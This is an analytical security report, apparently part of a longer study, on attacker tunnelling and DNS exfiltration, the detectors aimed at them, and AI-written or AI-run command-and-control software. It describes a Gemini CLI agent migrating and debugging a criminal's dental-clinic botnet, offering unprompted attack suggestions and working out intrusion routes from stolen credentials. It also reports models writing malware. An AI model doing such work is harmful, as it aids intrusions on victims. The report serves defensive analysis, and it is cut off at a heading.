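With a commercial relay service such as ngrok, the attacker and the compromised machine both connect out to the service's servers, which join the two connections. The attacker doesn't have to expose their own server, and the victim's logs show a connection to a legitimate company. During attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025, intruders used ngrok tunnels to deliver malicious scripts. Scattered Spider installed Pinggy and Teleport as well as ngrok, and routed Chisel's traffic through a Cloudflare relay address. A defender who removes one such tool therefore can't assume the intruder has lost access.

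### How one machine opens a route to others

A tunnel to a single file server is of limited use to an intruder who is still exploring, so intruders often run a proxy on the compromised machine instead. A proxy makes connections on behalf of other programs, and SOCKS is a common standard for this. The intruder's program sends the proxy an address and port, and the proxy opens a connection to that address and copies data in both directions. The intruder can name a different machine each time, so they can reach everything the compromised computer can reach. The Chisel tunnels in the Mexican government breach used SOCKS.

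BRICKSTORM, malware for Windows and VMware's virtual machine software, combines several of these methods. CISA, NSA and Cyber Centre's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025) attributes it to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, who use it to keep long-term access to networks. According to Security Affairs' *BRICKSTORM backdoor exposed*, the malware nests several layers of encryption inside web traffic, encrypts its DNS lookups and includes a SOCKS proxy. MITRE records that intruders have used the proxy to copy files from internal shared folders and code repositories.

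Attackers can also relay their traffic through a series of compromised machines (stepping stones). Defenders can look for a machine whose incoming and outgoing traffic rise and fall together, which suggests it is passing the same data along. In *Tracing the Chain*, Mathews, Wright and Hopper (2026) trained a neural network to match such pairs of connections, using simulated chains modelled on real SSH traffic. For protocols that send data in bursts, the model found more than 99% of the true pairs at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when traffic was observed at the edge of the computer network.

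As with beaconing, that rate would produce too many false alarms on a large network. The method also relies heavily on timing, and small artificial delays made it much less accurate. Chain length may help reduce false alarms, since administrators sometimes log in to one machine through another but seldom through a long series.

### How much a DNS lookup can carry

A DNS tunnel works even when the compromised machine can't connect directly to the attacker's server. *Domainator* (Petrov, Ruffing and colleagues, 2025) describes how. The attacker registers a domain, say example.com, and runs the server that answers lookups for it. The implant encodes a piece of stolen data as text, puts it in front of the domain and looks up the resulting name. The lookup goes to the company's resolver, the server that handles lookups for all its computers. The resolver has no stored answer for the new name,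 so it queries the attacker's server, which extracts the data from the name and puts the next order in its reply.

The data has to fit into a DNS name. The official rule, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Size limits*, allows 255 bytes for a whole name and 63 for each part between the dots. Raymond (2012), in *What is the real maximum length of a DNS name?*, explains that two of the 255 bytes don't correspond to any visible character, so a name has at most 253 visible characters.

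The attacker's domain and the dot before it use 12 of these in the example. Three more go on dots, because no part may be longer than 63 characters. That leaves 238. DNS doesn't distinguish capital letters from small ones, so a tunnel commonly uses an alphabet of 32 characters, each of which carries 5 bits:

238 × 5 / 8 ≈ 148 bytes

The implant also has to include which machine is sending and where the piece belongs in the file. If that takes 8 bytes, 140 are left for data. One megabyte (1,000,000 bytes) then needs about 7,100 lookups, and a gigabyte needs about 7.1 million. Every lookup needs a new name, because a resolver caches recent answers and won't forward a query it can already answer. An employee who visits a website all day may cause lookups for only a handful of names under its domain, so thousands of different names under one unfamiliar domain are suspicious.

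Real tunnels often carry less than this. Petrov and colleagues had seven DNS tunnelling programs upload the same files in an isolated laboratory. *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (Ruffing, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the uploads took 231 lookups with the open-source tool DNSCat2 and 5,196 with one version of RogueRobin, which attackers used against governments in the Middle East.

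Downloading data can be even slower than uploading it. A lookup that returns a single ordinary internet address delivers four bytes, so a one-megabyte tool takes 250,000 lookups. Other types of answer hold more, but some downloads would still have taken so long that Petrov and colleagues stopped recording downloads after 12 hours.

An attacker can lower the volume of lookups by waiting between them. Saitama, malware that attackers used against Jordanian officials in 2022, pauses for about a minute between lookups. At that pace, sending a megabyte would take five days even if every lookup used the longest name allowed. But a command to list a folder fits into one answer, and a 3-kilobyte private login key needs only about two dozen lookups. Counting lookups is therefore a good way to catch somebody copying a customer database through DNS, but it will often miss somebody sending a few commands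 a day.

### Measuring how random a name looks

Defenders can also examine the names themselves. People choose most website names to be readable, whereas encoded data looks like a random string. Shannon entropy puts a number on the difference:

H = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of the name's characters that are i, and the sum runs over each distinct character. The result is in bits per character. In "google", g and o each make up a third of the letters, and l and e a sixth each, which gives about 1.92 bits. All six characters in "k7q2xd" differ, which gives about 2.58 bits, the maximum for a six-character name. Longer names can score higher, so it makes sense to compare names of similar length.

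Entropy alone is weaker evidence than this example suggests, because ordinary names already score quite high. *Improving DNS Exfiltration Detection via Transformer Pretraining* (Tomić, Cvetanović and Tadić, 2026) measured two large collections of subdomains, the parts of names that come before the registered domain. Average entropy was 3.33 bits per character in a collection from a web crawl and 3.63 in one from a Serbian internet provider, which included some test tunnels. Many tunnels encode data in hexadecimal, which has only 16 digits and so can't exceed 4 bits per character, only slightly above the Serbian average.

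Some legitimate services also produce names that look like a tunnel's. Content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, generate subdomains automatically. Petrov and colleagues note that the Serbian records include lookups from Eset and McAfee antivirus programs, which send data out through DNS. Detectors therefore combine entropy with other measurements. Borges and Miani (2026), in *UFU-Do53-EXF and UFU-DoH-EXF*, use 29 measurements, including the length of the name, the share of digits, the number of lookups for each domain and the share of those that fail.

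### How well DNS-tunnel detectors work

Ruffing and colleagues look at how names change from one lookup to the next. Legitimate lookups under one domain tend to resemble each other, while a tunnel's names vary with the data inside them. Their detector collects 20 successive lookups for a domain and splits each subdomain in half. It then compares all 190 pairs of lookups using Nilsimsa, a spam-filtering method that gives similar codes to similar strings. A random forest, which Parssegny and colleagues also used on Cobalt Strike, classifies the group from the average, spread and extremes of the similarities.

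The researchers trained it on about 275,000 lookups from the seven programs in Petrov's laboratory and 179,000 legitimate ones from the Serbian provider. They tested it on six other sets of recordings. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect.

| Tunnelling traffic in the test | F1 score | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The training programs with altered settings | 0.970 | 0.31% |
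| Other recordings of DNSCat2 and Iodine | 0.993 | 0.15% |
| Four tools absent from the training data | 0.983 | 0.35% |
| DNSExfiltrator, also absent from training | 0.980 | 0.24% |
| A modified DNSExfiltrator | 0.977 | 0.09% |
| Cobalt Strike, from Parssegny's recordings | 0.989 | 0.05% |

The results on unfamiliar tools matter most here, because an attacker can always write a new tunnel or modify an existing one. Domainator, the earlier detector by Petrov and colleagues, scored 0.966 on its own data but only 0.77 on DNSExfiltrator. It also identified the malware in a recording less reliably after the researchers changed how a tool encoded its data. A detector that learns the general effect of carrying data in domain names seems to work better on new tools than one that learns the patterns of particular programs.

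The new detector can still miss a tunnel that is open but idle. One version of RogueRobin repeats the same lookup while it waits for orders, so the names it looks up never vary, which makes them look legitimate. In the test with altered settings, the detector missed 103 of 1,460 malicious groups, and 95 of these came from the two versions of RogueRobin. This traffic amounts to beaconing inside DNS, so the timing tests from the previous section might catch it. Ruffing and colleagues suggest adding timing information to the detector.

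Slow tunnels are also a problem for the detector. Saitama rotates among three domains, so at one lookup a minute the detector would need about an hour to collect 20 lookups for any one domain. When idle, Saitama sends only a burst of lookups every six to eight hours, and the researchers found that this traffic also often passed as legitimate. Saitama contributed fewer than 1% of the malicious lookups in the training data, so the high overall scores are weak evidence that the detector can catch slow tunnels.

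The scores also depend on the share of malicious groups in the tests, which was roughly half. Tunnels are rare on real networks, so a much larger share of the alerts there would be false. The legitimate lookups in all six tests came from the same provider as those in the training data, and another network might have different software and usage patterns.

Tomić and colleagues' detector classifies each subdomain by itself, which in principle suits slow tunnels, since it doesn't have to wait for more lookups. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict missing characters in ordinary subdomains and then to recognise tunnels. With a threshold chosen to allow 0.1% false positives, it found 99.3% of the malicious names in the test. But those names came from controlled and synthetic tests, and the study doesn't report results for slow tunnels separately.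 A version first trained on the web-crawl collection found 98.0%, fewer than the 98.5% found by a version with no such preparation, apparently because what counts as a normal name differs between collections.

Borges and Miani trained and tested detection models on a dataset of 5.35 million samples. Their best model missed two of 107,778 tunnelling samples and raised no false alarms on 962,436 harmless ones. But the malicious samples all came from DNSCat2 in one laboratory, and the researchers split them at random between training and testing, so the model was tested on the same tool and network it was trained on. Borges and Miani warn that the result doesn't show how the model would perform elsewhere, and they propose testing it on tools it wasn't trained on.

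Encryption hides much of this evidence. With DNS over HTTPS, a computer sends its lookups inside an encrypted web connection, which hides the names but not the sizes, timing and direction of the packets. Borges and Miani trained models on only these three features and got one false alarm and two misses in 204,452 connections, again with a single tool and a random split of the data. Encrypted tunnels can therefore leave a measurable pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that defenders could recognise an unfamiliar one.

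### Traces of the other tunnels

SSH, web and relay tunnels can carry far more data than DNS tunnels, so traffic volume is a weaker clue. A tunnel that carries a remote desktop may stay open for hours, and one that carries stolen files sends out much more than it receives. But video calls can also last for hours, and online backups also send more than they receive, so an analyst needs to know which machine opened the connection and whether there was a legitimate reason for it.

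| Tunnel | What the firewall records | What may look wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SSH | An encrypted login to an outside server | The user isn't an administrator; the port normally belongs to another protocol; the transfer is large and one-sided |
| Outgoing web tunnel | An encrypted web connection | It lasts for hours; the program isn't a browser; no other computer contacts the destination |
| Web tunnel through the victim's own server | Web requests from outside | One obscure page gets many requests; the web server opens connections to internal machines |
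| DNS | Lookups from the company's resolver | Names are long, varied and random; one domain gets thousands of lookups |
| Relay service | An encrypted connection to a known company | The machine belongs to someone who has no use for the service |

MITRE describes four ways to detect tunnels, one for each type of system. On Windows, it suggests watching for programs such as Plink and SSH that open outside connections, and checking whether the port and amount of data fit the program's normal use. On Linux, it also suggests looking for encrypted traffic on ports that usually carry unencrypted services. SSH is fairly easy to recognise on the wrong port because each side first sends its version in readable text. If the attacker wraps SSH in TLS, the analyst can't read that text and has to rely on the other signs.

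MITRE's advice for Macs covers SSH tunnels, private-network software and encrypted DNS. For VMware's ESXi, which runs many virtual machines on one computer, it recommends looking for connections that don't fit normal management traffic, such as SSH forwarding. ESXi servers attract intruders, as BRICKSTORM and the Ukrainian attack show. They also have few reasons to contact the internet, so an unexpected connection from one deserves more attention than the same connection from a laptop.

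Sysmon's records of which program opened each connection are as useful for detecting tunnelling as for detecting beaconing. They help less when the intruder uses an administrator's account and usual SSH program, because the destination and time of the connection may then be the only unusual things about it.

### Closing the ways out

Under a "default-deny" policy, the firewall blocks every outgoing connection that no rule allows. The payroll server mentioned earlier might then reach only its bank and its software supplier, which would block SSH tunnels, ngrok and the attacker's own relays. Office computers are harder to restrict because their users need the web, and an outgoing web tunnel uses the same port as a browser. A company can still send their web traffic through a proxy that blocks unknown or newly registered sites.

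Rules for outgoing traffic don't stop the kind of web tunnel that Sandworm first used, because the attacker connects to a web server that must accept connections from outside. To contain this kind of tunnel, the company has to limit which internal machines the server can contact.

In *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Rose, Liu and Gibson (2026) advise organisations to let only their authorised resolvers send DNS lookups to the internet. A firewall can enforce this easily for ordinary DNS, which has its own port. DNS over HTTPS is harder to block because it shares a port with web traffic. The guide recommends blocking the names and addresses of known public services that offer it.

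Sending all DNS lookups through the company's resolver lets defenders record which machine asked for each name, measure the names' length and entropy, and block a domain for the whole company at once. This doesn't stop a DNS tunnel by itself, because the resolver still forwards the implant's queries to the attacker's server. Defenders can stop the tunnel by having the resolver refuse to look up outside names for machines that never need them.

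The guide also recommends encrypting DNS traffic wherever possible. This is mostly compatible with monitoring if computers encrypt their lookups only as far as the company's own resolver, where the names are readable. The company then has to collect its records from the resolver, because a device that only listens to network traffic can't read the names. Encryption also adds to the resolver's work and makes faults harder to trace.

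A company with no software developers can block ngrok and similar relay services with little inconvenience. Web developers, however, rely on them to show clients previews and to receive test messages from outside payment services. A complete ban would slow that work and might push some developers towards less familiar services that the company hasn't thought to block. Their employer can instead allow one service, through company accounts and only on the machines that need it, and treat any other relay as suspicious.

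Such lists need continual upkeep because suppliers move their services to new addresses and departments buy new software. A missing rule can stop an update or an invoice. Small organisations may not have anyone to maintain the rules, and staff under pressure to restore a service tend to allow more than they need to. Even a well-chosen exception leaves a gap, because an intruder who takes over a developer's laptop can also use the permitted relay, and that laptop may hold the passwords to the company's code.

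## How language models write command-and-control software

Most of a command-and-control system is ordinary software. A delivery company might put an app in each van that contacts a central server every minute to report the van's position and collect the driver's next job. The server stores jobs and reports in a database, and a dispatcher follows the vans on a screen. An attacker's server, database and operator panel do the same for compromised machines. The developer also has to choose a message format and write tests.

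Other parts need specialist knowledge. Rootkits hide an intruder's programs and connections from the machine's administrators, often by altering the kernel, the core of the operating system. Specialists also write code that avoids security products or breaks out of containers, the isolated environments in which cloud servers run programs.

| Part | What it does | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
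| Server and database | Queue orders and store results | Very little; many business applications do the same |
| Operator panel | Lists machines and their output | Very little; it is usually a web page |
| Message format | Lets implant and server understand each other | Both ends have to follow it exactly |
| Tests | Show whether each part works | They need a clear description of what "works" means |
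| Rootkit | Hides the intruder from administrators | It depends on the kernel version, and a mistake can crash the machine |
| Evasion | Avoids the victim's security products | The developer rarely knows how the victim has set them up |

Language models help most with the ordinary parts of command-and-control software, such as servers and web pages. They have learned from a great deal of public code for these parts, and a developer can describe such a program precisely. Tests show within seconds whether it works, so an AI agent can correct its own mistakes. Models help less with kernel code, which has fewer public examples, and with avoiding detection, because a test on the developer's own computer can't show whether a victim's security team will notice the software.

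The security company Arctic Wolf found a worm whose name and log messages refer to DeepSeek, the Chinese language model that probably wrote it. The worm spreads from machine to machine and includes a peer-to-peer command system. It is also labelled a rootkit, but bugs prevent it from hiding anything.

Free frameworks such as Sliver already cover the ordinary parts of command-and-control software, so an attacker would gain more from help with the specialist parts. The best evidence that models can give such help comes from a framework called VoidLink.

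### VoidLink

VoidLink controls Linux machines, especially cloud servers. It has a rootkit and more than 30 plugins for tasks such as stealing passwords and breaking out of containers. The security company Check Point first described it on 13 January 2026 and thought a coordinated team had spent months building it. A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that one person had probably built it, with an AI agent writing almost all the code.

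The developer had left a server directory open to the internet. It held source code, plans, test reports and helper files from TRAE, a programming tool with a built-in AI agent. TRAE automatically saves parts of a user's instructions in these helper files, which the developer had apparently copied to the server along with the code.

The files show that the developer started with existing material. The instructions refer to a document about the system's architecture and to a small codebase, which the agent later rewrote completely. In *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), Check Point credits the developer with deep security knowledge, which it considers as important as the AI.

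Before writing code, the agent made a plan that divided the work among three teams: "Core" for the implant, "Arsenal" for the plugins and "Backend" for the server. The earliest planning document is dated 27 November 2025, and a test report from 4 December describes a working system of more than 88,000 lines. By then somebody had submitted a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and that copy led Check Point to investigate.

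The code follows the plan's style rules so closely that Check Point has little doubt the agent worked from them. Its researchers also gave the leaked plan to a model in TRAE, and the model gradually produced code similar to VoidLink's. This makes it more believable that a model wrote the original. But the researchers began with a finished plan, so their experiment doesn't show that a beginner could have written such a plan or recognized a bad one.

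### The 20 to 30 weeks in the plan

The earliest document schedules 20 weeks of work for the three teams, while other project files describe a 30-week effort. According to Check Point's digest, the work would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks, which would mean that one person did 90 team-weeks of work in about one week.

However, the schedule is no evidence of how long human programmers would have taken. A model wrote it for three teams that never existed, and nobody tested it by following it. The model had presumably learned from many corporate project plans, in which 20 or 30 weeks is a normal length, and a slightly different request might have produced a plan for 12 weeks or 50.

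This also compares a complete plan with a first working version. Check Point saw VoidLink gain more components after it began tracking the framework, so development continued after 4 December.

The line count is better evidence of who wrote the code than of how much time the model saved. Writing 88,000 lines in seven days means writing about 12,600 a day, or one every 2.3 seconds for eight hours. Nobody types or carefully reads code that fast, so most of it must have come from a model or from the earlier codebase. But models tend to add long comments and log messages, and a person might have done the same job in far fewer lines.

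### What other analysts found

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found VoidLink victims from as early as September 2025, more than two months before the date on the plan. Talos believes that these attacks used version 1.0 and that the leaked documents describe version 2.0. The week of development therefore looks more like a rewrite of a system already in use, which is much easier than designing a new one. Talos refers to a development time of around two months, and judges that a small team would have struggled to match it without an AI programming tool. This claim is more modest than Check Point's, but it is also an estimate.

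Talos saw no sign that the group using VoidLink relied on AI during its intrusions, and it can't rule out that some of those intrusions were authorised red-team exercises. VoidLink records every operator's actions and gives users different levels of access, features that a company with lawyers and managers would need but criminals seldom do.

The cloud security company Sysdig suspected AI involvement before Check Point revealed the leak. Its *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), published on 16 January, put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%. Sysdig pointed to the identical format of the debugging messages, the label "v3" on many components, and the placeholder name "John Doe" in a decoy reply. Its analysts thought that AI had written the routine code while a skilled Chinese-speaking developer supplied the architecture and kernel expertise. Check Point's digest later described the AI's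 role as invisible until the leak, which is too strong given Sysdig's estimate.

But Sysdig's distinction between the human's work and the machine's is probably too neat. The leaked files show that the agent also planned the architecture, and Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* found signs of AI in the kernel rootkit's source code, which Elastic had obtained from a separate leak. The code's comments explain steps that no kernel programmer would need explained, and its numbered rounds of fixes look like responses to a series of requests.

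The same files show that the specialist work was much harder. The rootkit went through at least four generations to suit different versions of Linux, and the component that hides network connections took ten attempts. An earlier method had made the kernel unstable. The collection also contained modules compiled for particular kernels, which indicates that somebody tested them on real systems. Elastic concludes that VoidLink is "clearly not a pure LLM [large language model] creation".

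Sysdig and Elastic differ on what the developer knew. If Sysdig is right, the AI mainly saved an expert's time. Elastic thinks somebody who understands how rootkits work, but can't program one, could now write one by testing a model's code and reporting the errors back to it. If that happened here, the AI supplied expertise the developer lacked, which is a larger uplift. The published evidence fits both accounts. Even in Elastic's account, the developer needed suitable test machines and enough knowledge to tell whether the rootkit was hiding what it should.

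### Slopoly

A criminal group that IBM calls Hive0163 used AI in a much simpler way in early 2026. The group steals companies' data and encrypts their files with the Interlock ransomware. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a backdoor that investigators found on a server during a ransomware attack and named Slopoly.

The attack began when a user followed instructions on a fake verification page and unknowingly ran a malicious script. The script installed NodeSnake, one of the group's regular backdoors. InterlockRAT, a more capable backdoor, came next, and the attackers deployed Slopoly only in the later stages.

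Slopoly is a script that sends basic information about the infected machine to its server every 30 seconds and checks for a command every 50. It runs any command it receives and returns the output. If each message opens a new connection, the script makes 4,608 connections a day. The two schedules overlap, so the gaps are uneven, but the pattern repeats every 150 seconds. A spectral test should easily detect both intervals.

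The script also contains an unused function for adding jitter to its timing, which IBM suggests is left over from repeated rounds of work with a model. A comment describes Slopoly as "polymorphic", meaning that it changes its own code to avoid recognition, but it can't do this. An analyst who relied on the names and comments would therefore overestimate the script's abilities. IBM calls it "mediocre at best" and suspects that a less advanced model wrote it, though a hasty request to a better model might have produced the same result.

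Hive0163 kept access to the server through Slopoly for more than a week. This shows that the backdoor worked, but is weak evidence of how well it avoided detection, since the group's older backdoors were in the same network. IBM couldn't recover any of the commands the attackers sent through Slopoly. Because Slopoly appeared so late, the investigators think the group was probably trying it out during a real attack.

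### What each attacker gained

Hive0163 needed Slopoly much less than VoidLink's developer needed an AI agent, and would still have controlled the server without AI. The group already had versions of its own framework in several programming languages, for Windows and Linux. InterlockRAT could open a tunnel into the victim's network, while Slopoly offered only basic remote commands.

The attackers may have gained a backup with little effort. If the defenders had found NodeSnake and InterlockRAT, a backdoor unknown to security products might have survived the clean-up. IBM stresses that AI shortens development and that groups can now treat such programs as disposable, but it didn't measure how long Slopoly took to make. An experienced programmer could write a script this simple without much trouble.

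VoidLink's developer gained more, producing a system with far more parts than one person could normally write in the time. But the developer also contributed more, including an architecture, some code, real machines for testing and probably an earlier version. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues similarly conclude that malicious code from a model is a starting point that someone with technical expertise has to finish.

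Beginners often fail at this stage. In several samples Arctic Wolf studied, a Python program tries to load Mimikatz, a tool for extracting Windows passwords, as if it were a Python library. No such library exists, so the program stops before it does anything. Arctic Wolf regards these failures as part of learning, since a beginner can paste the error into a chatbot and try again. That is plausible, but the samples are separate files, so they don't show how many of these people eventually succeeded.

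### How analysts recognise a model's work

These cases are relevant only if the analysts are right that a model wrote the code. Their evidence ranges from the code's style, which is easy to misread, to records of conversations with the model.

| Evidence | Available for compiled programs? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and descriptive names | Rarely | Careful programmers write them too, and anyone can delete them |
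| Log messages | Often | They may reflect a tidy programmer or a shared template |
| Plans and saved instructions | Yes, if the developer leaks them | Analysts see them only by luck |
| An AI company's account records | Yes | They cover one company's service and may not show what the user did with the code |

Slopoly was a script, so IBM could read exactly what the model had written, including its long comments, thorough error handling and clear variable names. Most implants are compiled into processor instructions, a process that removes the comments and usually many of the names. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security explains that log messages can survive because the program still needs their text. Kaye looks for messages with uniform structure, good grammar and sometimes emojis, but warns that code with these features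 isn't always written by a model.

VoidLink's compiled implant contained a lot of such text. *VoidLink*, Downing's analysis for the security company Ontinue, describes start-up messages with phases numbered up to 8, but with no phase 7 and two different functions labelled phase 5. A model answering separate requests could easily make these numbering mistakes, but so could two programmers. Downing also infers that nobody checked the code closely, since professional malware developers usually remove such messages. But the rootkit's repeated tests suggest that the developer did check whether the code worked and didn't tidy it afterwards.

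Clean code is particularly weak evidence that a language model wrote it. Trend Micro's *EvilAI Operators Use AI-Generated Code and Fake Apps for Far-Reaching Attacks* attributes a family of fake applications to AI largely because their code looks clean and legitimate. Competent programmers also write clean code, and these applications had to pass as real products.

Some traces are much harder to explain without a model. Arctic Wolf found citation markers in malicious code, in the format DeepSeek uses when it searches the web. A person would have no reason to type these, so somebody must have pasted in DeepSeek's output, but the markers don't show how much of the rest of the code came from it.

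Automated detectors of AI-written code don't solve the problem. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested them on source code from people and 77 language models. The detectors were trained on Python, Java and C++, then tested on other languages and other types of program. The score was the average of the F1 scores for human and AI code, and random guessing got 0.46 on the whole test.

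| Test material | Average score of the detectors |
|---|---|
| Familiar language, familiar type of program | 0.63 |
| New language, familiar type of program | 0.42 |
| Familiar language, new type of program | 0.20 |
| New language, new type of program | 0.21 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on a sample of the same code, scoring 0.62, but this is still far too unreliable to settle who wrote a piece of malware. The trained detectors all mislabelled some of the same human code as AI-generated, but at least one detector correctly labelled each AI-generated sample. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) found that the rate of false alarms also varies by programming language, with the worst about ten times the overall rate. VoidLink's implant is written in Zig, an uncommon language that Orel and colleagues' test didn't include. Malware is also unlike the programming exercises their detectors were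 trained on, and an analyst who has only a compiled program doesn't have the original source code to test.

Account records are more reliable because they contain the user's requests and the model's answers. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes Russian-speaking users who already understood Windows internals and used ChatGPT to help improve Windows malware and set up its command servers. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Korean-language users who tried to develop malware and command-and-control software. OpenAI (2025) also banned accounts whose users were working on a remote access trojan. Google reported that APT41, a Chinese state-linked group, used Gemini to help write a command-and-control framework called OSSTUN, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*.

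These records show that several kinds of attackers ask models for this help, but they are weaker evidence of how useful it was. The Record's *OpenAI takes down ChatGPT accounts linked to state-backed hacking, disinformation* quotes OpenAI's finding that its models gave the users no capabilities they couldn't have found in public sources. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the models of mid-2025 were much weaker than those available now.

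### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Analysts are most likely to recognise the use of AI when developers are careless. VoidLink's developer left a directory open, and Slopoly's developer left comments in the code. Check Point says that more capable users of AI leave far fewer traces on criminal forums, and it advises analysts to assume that AI was involved even when they see no sign of it. That assumption may be sensible for planning a defence, but it can't be used to count cases because no evidence could disprove it.

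The same bias affects the largest survey. Arctic Wolf searched malware collections from February 2025 to February 2026 for visible traces of AI and found 22,331 files. The rule with the most matches, 30% of them, looked for emojis in scripts. Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the files to known groups and concluded that most came from unknown or less skilled people. But skilled developers would probably delete emojis, so the search was bound to find mostly beginners. It could also have picked up scripts with emojis that people wrote without AI. Arctic Wolf examined only 92 files by hand, all of them scripts.

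Signature-based antivirus programs had missed 39% of the files when Arctic Wolf collected them. The company takes this as a sign of new or evasive code. Some may also have gone undetected because they were broken or harmless.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that only 12 of 405 samples with some connection to AI had appeared on the company's customers' computers. Seven of those 12 were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec. Unit 42 describes the rest as mostly research demonstrations, security tests and ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

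Despite its title, the survey uses customer records that end in June 2025, before VoidLink or Slopoly became known. The records also cover only computers that run the company's software. The finding is good evidence that public collections exaggerated the threat in early 2025, but it provides little evidence about late 2026.

The two surveys also count different things. Arctic Wolf looked for traces of AI in the code, whereas Unit 42 included malware that merely posed as an AI product. Trend Micro's report presents Recipe Lister, a fake recipe application, as an example of AI-generated code, but Unit 42's survey classes it as a "trojanized AI application" and treats the AI label as bait. Neither survey estimates what share of attackers' command-and-control software comes from language models.

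Published cases are also skewed towards striking ones, because security companies benefit from publicising them. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* counts four announcements of "first-ever" AI malware or AI attacks between July and November 2025, and finds that companies often claimed more than anyone could independently verify. One of the four, PromptLock, turned out to be a demonstration for an academic paper. Expel's *AI malware* recounts how executives used another paper to justify security spending before the publishers withdrew it. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins had pointed out that the paper linked AI to WannaCry, a 2017 attack that predates ChatGPT by more than five years.

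More cautious companies also have products to sell. Unit 42 reports that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample that reached a customer, and Arctic Wolf says its own product stopped most of the samples it tested. This commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to evidence that other analysts can check, though it doesn't make the companies' findings wrong. The evidence on VoidLink is unusually strong in this respect because several companies examined the program and Elastic's researchers found similar signs in a separate set of files. If VoidLink's developer had not left one directory open, the public evidence in January would have been little more than Sysdig's estimate of 70–80%.

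## How AI agents set up, run and repair attackers' infrastructure

Once a framework such as VoidLink is finished, an attacker still has to rent a server, install the software, connect it to a relay and give the implants the right address. The attacker then has to keep track of the compromised machines, issue commands, and find out why a machine has stopped checking in. Most of the framework is written once, but running it is daily work, like that of the dispatchers and technicians at the delivery company in the earlier comparison.

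Attackers can download command-and-control frameworks for free, but they still have to set up, run and repair the infrastructure themselves. Help with that work could therefore matter more than help with writing code, especially to a beginner who has downloaded Sliver and can't get it running.

### Reading the error and trying again

Suppose the attacker from the earlier example moves to a new server, and the clerk's computer stops checking in. With a chatbot, the attacker has to describe the problem, try the suggested fix by hand and copy the result back. If they don't know which log to open, they can't give the chatbot the information required to diagnose the problem. An agent with access to the server can open the logs itself, guess the cause, change a setting and run a test. If the test fails, the agent can use the new error message to rule out a possible cause and try again.

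The agent doesn't have to be right the first time, because each round may take only seconds. If every attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, six attempts would fix the fault about 91% of the time:

1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.91

This calculation overstates the agent's chance of success because it treats the attempts as independent. A model that has misdiagnosed a fault will tend to make the same mistake again.

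The method works best when a fault produces a clear message and a failed attempt has no consequences. Both are usually true on the attacker's own server, but on a victim's network a wrong guess can lock an account or set off an alert. Some faults produce no message, and the only symptom is that the machines don't appear.

### Patriot Bait

The most detailed public record of an agent doing this work comes from a campaign called Patriot Bait. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, examines 200 session logs dated 19 March to 21 April 2026. They come from a Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro, who used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent. The logs show one person controlling eight computers at a dental clinic, with access to the clinic's database.

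In the operator's old system, the clinic's machines used tunnels through Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for websites, but security software had begun to block the tunnels. In the new system, the machines would check in with a server every five seconds and collect any waiting commands. On 23 March the operator had the agent summarise the old system in a two-page guide, then told it in one short instruction to study the migration.

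| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 12:42 | The operator gives the instruction | 0 |
| 12:48 | The new server and its tunnel are running | 6 minutes |
| 14:20 | The operator returns from a break, and the agent reports that no machines have connected | 1 hour 38 minutes |
| 15:12 | The agent finds that the old and new servers are both receiving traffic, and tells the operator to shut down the old one | 2 hours 30 minutes |
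| 15:22 | The operator shuts it down, and the agent confirms that all the machines are back | 2 hours 40 minutes |

The agent fixed two faults in the first six minutes without help from the operator. The server that delivered the implant returned an error, and then Cloudflare's filter blocked the requests. Both faults produced a response the agent could read.

The third fault took much longer. Cloudflare was dividing the clinic's traffic between the old server and the new one, and the agent saw only an empty list of machines, with no error message. To find the cause, the agent had to consider how the two servers affected each other. A person then had to switch off one of them to fix the fault.

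The agent got a server running in the six minutes given in the title, but the operator waited 2 hours 40 minutes for working control of the botnet. The operator's break accounts for up to 92 minutes of that, and TrendAI's timeline doesn't show whether the agent did anything useful during it. The reconnection came 62 minutes after the operator returned. TrendAI says the debugging after the migration took ten minutes, but that covers only the last step in the timeline.

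Even the longer figure leaves out some of the work. The operator had already infected the eight computers, so the migration didn't involve breaking into anything. The agent also started from a written description of a system that had worked before.

The agent also ran the botnet day to day. The operator asked in Russian which machines were online or what files were on the dentist's computer, and the agent sent the commands to the server and reported the results. The operator didn't have to learn a control panel, but this saved little effort, because a commercial panel shows the same information in a click or two and the botnet had only eight machines.

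The agent also made unprompted suggestions, such as a use for an idle machine. TrendAI counts 59 of them in the migration session, but does not count how many the operator followed or how many were good.

In another attack, the operator gave the agent data stolen from a password manager. The agent worked out which company the victim could access, how to reach its private network and where to find an internal administration page. The attack failed because the session grew too long for the model to keep track of what it was doing. In another session, the agent refused to build a program that would spread by itself.

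### What the 89% measures

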